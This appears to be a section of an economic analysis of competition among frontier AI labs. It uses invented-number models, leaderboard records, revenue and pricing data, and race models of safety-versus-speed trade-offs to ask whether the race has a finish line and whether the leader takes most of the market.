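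A simplified example with invented numbers shows that a lab can have reason to accelerate even if it doubts there is a finish line. Suppose the first of two labs to reach AGI would earn $1 trillion and the second $400 billion, and that accelerating costs $50 billion and raises a lab's chance of being first from 50% to 70% if its rival doesn't accelerate. The extra 20 percentage points are worth $120 billion, so both labs accelerate, and each is back at 50% with $50 billion less. If there is no finish line, the second lab catches up and earns as much as the first, so accelerating gains nothing. An uncertain lab gains on average from accelerating if it puts the chance of a finish line above 42%. If being first is worth $6 trillion more than being second, that threshold falls to about 4%.

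One lab's belief that winning would end the race can change the race for the others. In a Tullock contest between two labs over a market worth $1 trillion, each lab spends $250 billion and expects a profit of $250 billion if both value the market correctly. Now suppose one lab believes that winning would also end the race, which makes the prize worth $4 trillion to it, and the other lab knows this but doesn't share the belief.

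| Amounts in billions of dollars | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 640 | 160 |
| Expected share of the market | 80% | 20% |
| Expected profit if there is no finish line | 160 | 40 |

One firm's mistaken belief in a decisive lead raises total spending from $500 billion to $800 billion. The sceptic's best response is to spend less, so the believer ends up with most of the market. The mistaken belief can therefore produce a large lead, although the believer would have earned more if it had valued the prize correctly.

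There is some evidence that people at the labs hold such beliefs. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* quotes an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Abraham and colleagues note that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI staff to work 60 hours a week, which he described as necessary to win the race to AGI. Both men have reasons to make AI sound momentous to investors and employees. Clark could also expect AI to automate research without thinking that the first lab to do it wins for good.

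How a lab uses its compute would be better evidence of whether it expects the race to end than what its executives predict. If it expected automated research to decide the race, it would keep its best model for its own researchers and give them chips that could be earning money from customers. A lab that expected the race to continue would sell access to the model as soon as it safely could, since rivals would match it within months anyway. Labs already know how they divide their chips between research and customers, and outsiders could see part of that division if labs published their research budgets, as Cunningham and colleagues want.

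## How do firms behave in a race with no finish line?

If no discovery ends the race, a lab earns a stream of profit instead of a single prize. Its profit is higher while it is ahead, and it can lose any lead it gains. Economists have studied such races since the 1980s, and Aoki (1991) called her model of competition in new products "an endless race". The reasoning that makes a follower quit a patent race works backwards from the last step, so it fails when there is no last step.

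### An example with three positions

In an example with invented numbers, two firms compete and neither is ever more than one step ahead. A firm earns 4 a year when it is ahead, 1 when the two are level and 0 when it is behind. Each firm advances at a rate of 1 a year, and the discount rate is 0.1.

Write $V_A$, $V_L$ and $V_B$ for the value today of all future profit to a firm that is ahead, level or behind. They satisfy

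$$0.1V_A=4+c\,(V_L-V_A)$$

$$0.1V_L=1+(V_A-V_L)+(V_B-V_L)$$

$$0.1V_B=0+c\,(V_L-V_B)$$

where $c$ is the rate at which the follower catches up, which is 1 to begin with. The left side is the yearly return that an owner with a 10% discount rate would require. The right side is this year's profit, plus the chance per year of each change in position multiplied by how much that change is worth. A level firm faces two possible changes, because either firm may advance first. When one firm is ahead, only the follower's success changes anything.

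Let $a$ be how much more a firm is worth when ahead than when level, and $b$ how much less it is worth when behind than when level. Subtracting the equations from one another gives $(1.1+c)\,a=3+b$ and $(1.1+c)\,b=1+a$. With $c$ at 1, $a$ is 2.1 and $b$ is 1.5. Raising $c$ to 3 adds copying to the model and cuts the follower's average time to catch up from a year to four months.

| Catch-up rate | Value when ahead | Value when level | Value when behind | Premium for being ahead | Share of time the firms are level |
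|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 18.6 | 16.5 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 33% |
| 3 a year | 14.8 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 0.8 | 60% |

The follower earns nothing now, but it is worth 80% as much as the leader because it will probably lead later. In a patent race, the follower would be worth nothing once the leader had won.

Copying cuts the premium by more than half, for the same reason it cuts the value of a short lead. It also makes the follower poorer, even though the follower is the one copying, because the two firms together earn 4 when one is ahead and only 2 when they are level, and copying keeps them level more of the time.

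The example holds effort fixed, so it cannot show how hard the firms would try. An immediate advance is worth 2.1 to a level firm in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so the firm would presumably do less research in the second, but the example has it advance at the same rate in both.

### Does the leader or the follower work harder?

*Innovation and Industry Evolution* (Reinganum, 1985) models a sequence of innovations in which each winner leads the industry until the next one. The leader gains less from the next innovation than a challenger would, because the innovation would replace profits the leader already earns (the replacement effect). The leader therefore spends less on it than each challenger does, and tends to lose its position.

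Firms may behave differently if a leader's success also makes catching up harder. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) let the gap between two firms widen or narrow depending on how hard each one works. Among several effects, they find that the gap tends to move in whichever direction increases the firms' combined profit.

In the example, suppose the next success decides whether the leader keeps its lead or the firms draw level. The leader has 3 a year to lose and the follower has 1 a year to gain, so the leader has more reason to work. The difference between these two amounts equals how much higher total profit is when one firm is ahead. Now suppose the firms sold such different products that each earned 3 when level. Their total profit when level would be 6 instead of 2. The leader would have only 1 to lose and the follower would have 3 to gain, so the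 follower would work harder.

In *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, Hörner (2004) measures the state of competition by how many more innovations one firm has made than the other. A firm invests either to put its lead out of reach, once it is far enough ahead, or to regain the lead when it is behind. Competition is not generally fiercest when the firms are closest. This undermines the prediction, shared by Grossman and Shapiro and by Harris and Vickers (1987), that research speeds up as a race tightens. A close race between labs therefore does not by itself show that they are racing as hard as they can.

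Doraszelski (2003) argues that existing models could not explain the race to sequence the human genome. Celera Genomics started as the underdog and, by his account, beat the publicly funded Human Genome Project to a draft in 2000. Multistage models predict that the underdog would give way to the leader. Because the genome race had a finish line, it is stronger evidence against those models than for any model of a race without one.

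For AI, which side is right depends mostly on whether a longer lead takes longer to close. If a lab two generations behind can distil the newest model and skip the generation in between, a leader gains little by extending its lead, and Reinganum's answer is more plausible. If AI speeds up AI research, each step ahead makes the next one easier, and the leader has good reason to keep extending its lead. Open-weight labs have so far followed the leaders with short lags, which favours the first possibility, at least for abilities that distillation transfers well.

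### How copying can speed up the frontier

The three-position example can include effort at the price of one more invented assumption. Suppose that advancing at a rate of $h$ a year costs $h^2$ a year, in the same units as profit, and that copying adds to the follower's catch-up rate for free. A level firm raises its rate until the cost of a little more, $2h$, equals the premium for being ahead. A follower does the same with the value of catching up. The leader does no research, because its lead cannot exceed one step. Solving the equations again, a level firm's rate is

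$$h=\sqrt{q^2+3}-q$$

where $q$ is the discount rate plus the rate of copying. In the table, the frontier advances whenever a level firm moves ahead. A follower that catches up does not advance it.

| Rate of copying | Research rate of a level firm | Follower's own research rate | Share of time the firms are level | Advances of the frontier per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.63 | 0.85 | 21% | 0.67 |
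| 2 a year | 0.62 | 0.24 | 64% | 0.80 |
| 6 a year | 0.24 | 0.08 | 93% | 0.45 |

Copying makes firms do less research in every position, but moderate copying makes the frontier advance faster. Only research by level firms moves the frontier, and copying keeps firms level for three times as long. When copying is very fast, the drop in research outweighs the extra time spent level, and the frontier slows down.

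Without copying, a firm that is level with its rivals spends about 2.7 a year on research while earning 1. It accepts the loss because taking the lead is worth so much. A lab in this position can therefore be planning sensibly when it loses money, even if it doesn't believe in a final prize.

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers, 2001) models a whole economy in which a firm that is behind has to catch up before it can compete for the lead. A little imitation almost always raises growth, because it leaves more industries with evenly matched firms, but too much lowers it. Tougher competition between products also tends to raise growth, since evenly matched firms innovate to escape it. If frontier AI works this way, some copying could reduce the labs' profits while speeding up the race.

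The result depends heavily on the leader resting while it is ahead. If leaders keep advancing, the frontier can move even when firms are not level, and copying is less useful. The record of frontier models gives some idea of whether leaders rest.

### How often the lead has changed

Epoch AI tracked which model scored highest on its index at each date. GPT-4 led for 352 days until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took first place in turn, and their median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest lead after GPT-4's was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

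According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead "changed hands 17 times", but many of those changes were from one OpenAI model to another. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, only nine of the 17 came from a different company than the model they replaced. The table groups the records by company, with release dates from that list.

| Company in first place | From | Days |
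|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Until September |

Between GPT-4's loss of first place and June 2026, OpenAI led about 80% of the time, Anthropic 15% and Google 5%. The median model held first place for seven weeks, but OpenAI led for most of those two years.

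The lead has kept changing since. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place in September 2026 with a score of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic retook it in November when Fable 5.2 scored 174. That makes 11 changes in which company leads, though Globaia, which charts the same data, counts 12. Such counts can shift because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as it adds models and tests. An earlier edition of the index showed Google leading for two weeks in February 2026, but this list does not.

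Epoch AI also counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June with 162.5, against 161.7 for the model it replaced, but the plausible range for each score was about six points wide. Counting only clear differences would produce fewer changes of leader and longer periods in the lead.

Anthropic went almost two years without first place before regaining it in June 2026, which contradicts the patent race prediction that followers give up once they fall behind. Its return fits a continuing race, where a follower stays in because it may lead again.

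The record is weaker evidence of who works harder. In Reinganum's model, a leader is less likely than any single challenger to make the next advance, and in the three-position example it never does. Yet in eight of the 17 cases the leader set the next record, and each time the leader was OpenAI. Two of the eight were small improvements on its own recent models (o3-pro beat o3 by half a point, and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3). The other six suggest that OpenAI kept up its effort, though it may have had more researchers and chips than its rivals.

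Release dates are also a poor guide to when a lab pulled ahead. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If a lab holds back a finished model until a rival launches, it will seem to have responded within days.

A little evidence supports the example's assumption that labs earn less when they are close together. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days later at the same price, which was also a fifth below GPT-6 Astra's. But cheaper computing could explain both cuts.

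### Different leaders for different tasks

The leader on an index that averages many tests can change often while the leader on each task stays the same. Suppose Lab A scores 170 in programming and 160 in mathematics, and Lab B scores 162 and 172. Lab B leads on average, 167 to 165. If the labs take turns releasing models, starting with Lab A, and each model scores 4 points higher in both subjects than the lab's previous one, the leader on the average changes with every release, but Lab A always leads in programming and Lab B in mathematics.

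GPT-6 Astra's overall lead in September was uneven across subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that it scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's separate mathematics scale. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167, so a customer who wanted a programming assistant had no reason to care that the overall lead had changed.

The next table compares the best-placed model from each of the three companies in November 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. The first three rows are test scores that appeared with Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.2, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The last two rows come from Arena, where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, as listed in ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Front-end work means building the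 part of a website or program that users see.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% | Hindustan Times |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% | Hindustan Times |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% | Hindustan Times |
| User votes, all questions | 1507 | Outside the top ten | 1526 | ITHome |
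| User votes, front-end work | 1838 | 1764 | 1768 | ITHome |

Anthropic chose which tests to publish, so the first three rows may favor it, although it did publish one that Google won. The votes show which answer people prefer, which is not always the more capable one.

Three months are not enough to call these differences lasting, but user votes showed the same pattern a month earlier, when ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) also had Google first overall and Anthropic first in front-end work. Google led the broader coding ranking in that October list, though its lead was within the margin of error. Anthropic's strength therefore seems to be in particular kinds of programming.

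Price can also put one lab ahead of another when their index scores are equal. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored both GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 at 53 on its index in September, but Astra cost about 40% as much per task. Astra was clearly ahead for buyers with a lot of routine work.

Customers may care less about a high score than these rankings imply. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. If buyers judge models mainly by whether they can do a particular job, a one-point lead on a general index may add very little profit. The three-position example, in which the leader earns 4 a year and a level firm earns 1, would then exaggerate the reward for being first on the index, and a lab might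 gain more by becoming reliable at one job.

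## Does the leading lab take most of the market?

Unlike the firms in a patent race, labs sell competing models at the same time. The leader may still earn most of the revenue (economists call this a winner-take-most market), or several labs may share it more evenly.

### What could concentrate the market

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) warn that AI could follow the path of the big digital platforms. Many platform markets began with one pioneer, then went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses, until one or a few survivors earned monopoly profits.

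A lab pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Adapting the model to a particular job costs much less, and each answer costs little. The same model can check code, edit text and plan holidays, so a lab can spread the training cost over many industries.

Suppose, for illustration, that developing models costs a lab $10 billion a year and serving customers costs 40 cents per dollar of revenue. A lab with $50 billion of revenue keeps $20 billion, while a lab with $20 billion keeps only $2 billion. A lab needs about $17 billion to break even, so a $100 billion market has room for at most six equal labs. If development costs triple, it has room for two, or four if the market also doubles. Korinek and Vipra argue that for real labs, too, rising training costs reduce the number that a market of a given size can support, while growing demand increases it, and that it is unclear whether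 costs or demand will grow faster.

Anthropic's accounts show how much scale can help. The company published them in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file before selling shares to the public. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), compute cost Anthropic 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% in the first half of 2026. Spending on compute nearly quadrupled, but revenue rose 14-fold.

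The improvement stopped in the third quarter. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives the rise in compute spending over nine months, which implies about $9.8 billion for the quarter, or 58% of revenue. Anthropic also returned to an operating loss (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). These figures combine training and serving costs, so they can't show how much of the earlier gain came from spreading a fixed cost over more customers.

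The data that users generate could also concentrate the market, by reinforcing a lead. In a simplified model of this feedback, the leader's advantage in quality is $d$, and it brings the leader extra sales of $kd$. Data from those extra customers adds $\eta$ to the advantage per unit of sales each year, while old data loses its value at rate $\mu$. The advantage then changes by

$$\dot d=(\eta k-\mu)\,d$$

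If $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\eta k$ is 0.3, the advantage halves in about three and a half years. If $\eta k$ is 0.7, it doubles in the same time, and the leader eventually takes the market. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) derives a threshold of this kind from a fuller model and argues that the industry crosses it as labs train more on human feedback and synthetic data. Korinek and Vipra are more cautious. They say user data is not the main source of better models and cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour the laggard if extra data quickly becomes less useful.

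AI also lacks most of the network effects that helped the platforms, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another person joins. But Korinek and Vipra think habit makes users much harder to win over. Flat subscription fees strengthen habit, because someone who already pays for one assistant has to pay a second full fee to use another. A business that buys by the token, however, pays only for what it uses from each supplier. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

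Bundling is another way to keep customers. Google and Microsoft have added AI to Gmail and Office, and a customer who already has an assistant there needs a good reason to buy another. In the third quarter of 2026, more than half of the Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and one of its own applications, up from about 30% in late 2025. Leaving is more work for customers who use both, although the rise may only mean that Anthropic's applications were popular.

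### How customers choose between models

The best public evidence on customers comes from marketplaces that sell many companies' models. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. He found that new models reach a stable level of use within weeks, and that many applications use several models at once.

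*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter with Microsoft Azure records of how much each firm used each model between July 2023 and June 2025. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50%. Most of those firms still sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model, so Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly trying out the others.

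The Azure records are of little use for studying switching between rival labs. Azure sold OpenAI's models at the time but not Anthropic's, and a firm that used two OpenAI models counted as using several models. OpenRouter covers almost all the labs, but its customers are mostly young software companies, and programming accounts for nearly half of its recent use. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter has just under 1% of the market for running models.

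On OpenRouter, the most popular model usually lost first place within a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. Different models led in different uses. Programmers mostly chose models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play chose much weaker ones. At least 90% of tokens went to models well below the most intelligent one available.

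New models often took few customers from rivals. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude Sonnet, its mid-sized model, demand for it came mainly from the previous version. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 grew without immediately reducing the use of other models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* describes a later workshop where Fradkin presented the same conclusion.

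Customers responded weakly even to price differences between companies hosting the same open-weight model. A host that cut its price by 10% sold only slightly over 10% more tokens. Differences in speed and reliability between hosts may explain part of this. The estimate covers day-to-day changes, and customers may switch more over several months.

### Falling prices and open weights

If several labs sold identical models, they would undercut each other until the price of an answer only covered the cost of producing it. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and it would leave nothing to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this in November 2024, when 16 labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 and, according to many observers, leading labs barely covered their running costs.

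Prices have certainly fallen, but the size of the fall depends on what the researcher holds constant.

| Study | What is compared | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Models matching the best of 2023 | Down about 1,000-fold by late 2025 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Average price paid per token on OpenRouter | Roughly constant |
| Du | Economy models | Halves every 1.1 years |
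| Du | Mid-tier models | Halves every 1.55 years |
| YipitData | Average price on OpenRouter | Down about 15% in the first quarter of 2026 |

A thousandfold fall in about two and a half years means the price of a given quality halved every three months. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds much slower declines within each tier of models, probably because the models in a tier also get better. It also reports a 600-fold fall in token prices since 2020. A price that halves every 1.1 years falls only about 40-fold in six years, so the 600-fold fall must partly reflect a move to cheaper kinds of model. The figure from YipitData (2026), a market data company, depends on what developers chose to buy, and many had moved to low-cost models.

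In 2025 the average price paid stayed level because customers bought better models. Half of all tokens went to models scoring above 0.30 on the OpenRouter study's intelligence scale in January 2025, and above 0.44 by the end of the year, according to a later version of the study (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*) quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. A lab can therefore keep its prices up by continuing to improve its models, although its older models soon compete with much cheaper ones.

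Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet they never had more than 30% of tokens on OpenRouter. With 30% of tokens at a tenth of the price, they would earn about 4% of revenue, which matches Mozilla's estimate for the wider market. Customers are evidently paying for something the benchmarks don't measure, which could be reliability, support or better performance on long tasks.

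Closed labs also changed their prices less often. In an average week in 2025, prices changed for under 1% of closed-model tokens and more than 10% of open-model tokens. Price competition between the closed labs has since become more visible. OpenAI used discounts to undercut Anthropic in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, and OpenAI's enterprise sales doubled in the third quarter.

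### Who earns the revenue

At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI, according to figures cited by Korinek and Vipra. Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, had 30%, and Google had 7%. At that point it looked as if OpenAI had already won the market.

The table compares OpenAI with Anthropic since then. Anthropic's figures come from its filing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). US law makes the company liable for misstatements in the filing. OpenAI has not published its accounts. Its quarterly figures come from the news site The Information, as cited by Asianet Newsable, and its 2025 figure comes from Hindustan Times.

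| Period | OpenAI, press reports | Anthropic, company filing | OpenAI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13 billion | $4.6 billion | 74% |
| January to March 2026 | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | 55% |
| April to June 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 37% |
| July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion | 37% |

Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI leaves out the cloud companies' share. The difference is large enough to have confused investors. In September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annual revenue rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the figure to about $50 billion. *From Bad To Worse* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a post hostile to OpenAI, says that the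 company attributed the gap to partners' gross sales. If the ratio of 70 to 50 held all quarter, OpenAI would have had revenue of about $14 billion by Anthropic's method, or 45% of the two labs' total.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the two labs' combined annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. That is 3.5-fold growth, so more than 70% of the August figure is new spending. OpenAI's share could therefore have halved while its revenue rose every quarter and it lost hardly any customers.

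Some customers probably switched between labs in the autumn. A Wall Street Journal chart of OpenRouter data, which Freedom Bunker describes, shows that OpenAI's share of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 came out in September. It then fell to the mid-30s by the end of November. If no one had left OpenAI, spending on Anthropic would have had to grow about 2.8-fold in little more than two months to cause that fall. Anthropic's total revenue had grown by less than half in the previous quarter.

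Model quality seems to have affected revenue for both labs. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's slower third quarter mainly on models that customers liked less than OpenAI's. OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target, which the Journal's unnamed sources similarly blamed on customers' disappointment with GPT-6.2. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had publicly confirmed the $50 billion figure, but only for the end of September.

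Five customers provided about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a few buyers' decisions could change market shares substantially. The filing also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much in total. The figure would be the same if half of them had left and the rest spent 18 times as much, so it doesn't show how many stayed.

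The market for chatbots may be more stable than the market for programming tools. ChatGPT is still the most popular chatbot, while Anthropic's growth came mainly from selling coding agents to businesses. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, argues that tokens are a better measure of leadership than revenue, and that OpenAI is gaining share of tokens because it charges less. That measure favors his investment. Revenue also matters more for whether a lab can stay in the race, because the lab has to pay for its next model.

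### What second place is worth

The theories' predictions differ most for the second-placed lab. The next table uses the earlier invented costs of $10 billion a year for development and 40% of revenue for serving. In every case except the prize race, the leader gets 60% of revenue, the second lab 30% and the third 10%.

| Yearly profit in billions of dollars | Leader | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
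| Prize race, market of 100 | 50 | −10 | −10 |
| Winner-take-most, market of 100 | 26 | 8 | −4 |
| The same, with development costing 30 | 6 | −12 | −24 |
| Development costing 30, market of 200 | 42 | 6 | −18 |

In the prize race, the second lab has no income to fund another attempt, but in the winner-take-most market it can pay for its next model. The third lab could also survive if catching up cost $6 billion instead of $10 billion, for example through distillation. But if development costs rise much faster than revenue, only the leader makes money, and the market becomes a prize race.

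The revenue data fit a winner-take-most market better than a prize race. OpenAI's quarterly revenue grew by 75% between the first and third quarters of 2026, even though Anthropic had overtaken it. OpenAI lost first place despite its huge early lead and the data it had from users. The leader's 63% share counts only OpenAI and Anthropic. Including Google would lower that share, but Google's AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business.

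The data give less support to the idea that the second lab covers its own costs. When Anthropic was far behind in 2025, it had an operating loss of $8.1 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, so customers covered about 36% of its costs. Investors paid for most of its recovery. OpenAI is now in a similar position, and the Journal puts its compute commitments at around $750 billion through the end of the decade. By early December it was still struggling to complete a funding round at a lower valuation than it had first sought, according to Freedom Bunker.

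Investors still valued the second-place lab highly in November. Anthropic was worth $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading, and OpenAI about $1.27 trillion on the private market. Investors may have expected both companies to last, or they may have expected one to take the whole market and given OpenAI a 41% chance of being that one. Revenue is less ambiguous evidence, because customers pay for the model they are using now, whichever lab they expect to win.

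## What happens when a lab can trade safety for speed?

In the patent race formula, a firm can go faster only by spending more. A real lab can also go faster by testing its models for less time, or by moving chips and researchers from safety work to the next model. If haste raises the chance of a disaster that hurts every lab, the lab that hurries gets all of the advantage but bears only part of the added risk.

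### How a lead affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The team with the highest score, $c-s$, builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

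A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. To beat a leader with safety level $s$, the follower must cut its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$. It then wins, and its AI works with probability $s-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability $s$, which is worth $s(1-e)$ to the follower. Cutting safety therefore pays if

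$$s-\Delta>s(1-e),\quad\text{or}\quad s>\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader sets its safety at $\Delta/e$, its lead divided by the level of enmity, capped at 1. With more safety it would lose to a less cautious follower, and with less it would add risk without any benefit. A lead of 0.3 at enmity 1 allows a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. At enmity 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

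| Leader's advantage | Disaster risk at enmity 1 | At enmity 0.5 | At enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Capability and safety are on the same scale, so a lead of 0.3 means the follower must give up 30% of full precautions to catch up. Nobody has measured a real lab's lead in these units.

A company's enmity can simply be the profit it loses by coming second. If the leader in a winner-take-most market earns $26 billion a year, the second lab earns $8 billion and a disaster leaves both with nothing, the second lab's enmity is about 0.69. If the leader is ahead by 0.3, the chance of disaster is 57%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this set-up to study a promise to share the profits from a very powerful AI. If the winner gave the loser 20% of a winner-take-all prize, a leader with the same 0.3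 lead could raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.4.

More teams make a close finish more likely. If capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the gap between the best two of $n$ teams averages $1/(n+1)$. At enmity 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. These figures assume that teams can see each other's capabilities, and the risk is different if they can't.

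Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging teams into joint projects. They also suggest favouring research methods in which taking risks adds little speed.

Frontier labs have small leads, which make a race more dangerous under this formula. But the formula applies to a single contest that settles everything. A lab that loses first place on a benchmark index can regain it a few months later, so it has much less reason to trade safety for speed on any one release.

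### Racing over many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds and a large prize at the end. Developers can work safely or unsafely, and in the main example unsafe developers go 1.5 times as fast. An unsafe developer may lose everything it has earned in a setback. Developers tend to copy whichever behaviour has earned more.

If the final prize is close, the result depends on the chance that unsafe work causes a setback. Two unsafe developers reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones and share it, so they are better off as a pair if that chance is below 33%. But an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from a safe rival. Averaged over safe and unsafe opponents, and barring a setback, it wins three times as much as a safe developer, and sooner. Cutting corners therefore spreads whenever the chance of a setback is below 78%.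 Between 33% and 78%, all developers would be better off if everyone worked safely, but competition leads them to work unsafely.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in this middle range. Below 33%, they think it would hold back useful progress. However, they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to everyone else, so the range in which the public would want regulation is probably wider.

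If the final prize is far away, each round's income matters more than the prize, and safe developers usually do better. A continuing race between labs that depend on current sales is closer to this case, unless the labs believe a decisive prize is near.

### Why more labs may mean more risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. More speed gives a firm a better chance of reaching AGI first, while more safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of them go into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

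A simpler model with invented numbers shows why. Each of $n$ equal firms puts a share $u$ of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the resources put into speed, and the chance of disaster equals the winner's $u$. The winner gets $V$ if there is no disaster, and every firm loses $D$ if there is one.

If a firm raises its speed spending by 1%, its chance of winning rises by only $(n-1)/n$ of 1%, because its own spending is part of the total. If it wins, the chance of disaster is also 1% higher than before. The firm stops when the two effects balance:

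$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,(1-u)\,V=u\,(V+D)$$

The left side grows with the number of firms, so $u$ grows too. The table sets both $V$ and $D$ at $1 trillion.

| Number of firms | Chance of disaster | Expected gain or loss per firm, $ billion | The same for a firm that drops out, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +200 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −200 |
| 4 | 27% | −91 | −250 |
| 5 | 29% | −143 | −273 |
| 10 | 31% | −241 | −308 |

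With four firms, each expects to lose $91 billion by racing. Each keeps racing because, if it stopped, the other three would continue, and it would expect to lose $250 billion with no chance of winning the prize. If all four stopped, none would lose anything.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar cutoff. Below a critical market size, a firm expects to gain from AGI. Above it, firms race to build AGI even though they expect it to make them worse off. In the simpler model, firms expect to lose from the race when there are more than $2+V/D$ of them. If a disaster costs each firm a tenth of the prize, the cutoff is 12 firms. If it costs each firm ten times the prize, the cutoff is 2.1, so firms expect to lose when as few as three are racing.

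It is unclear which case applies to AI labs. A company can't lose more than it is worth, which would keep $D$ low, but the people who run it could die in the disaster. An executive who counted only the company's losses would like a bet that one who counted lives would find terrible.

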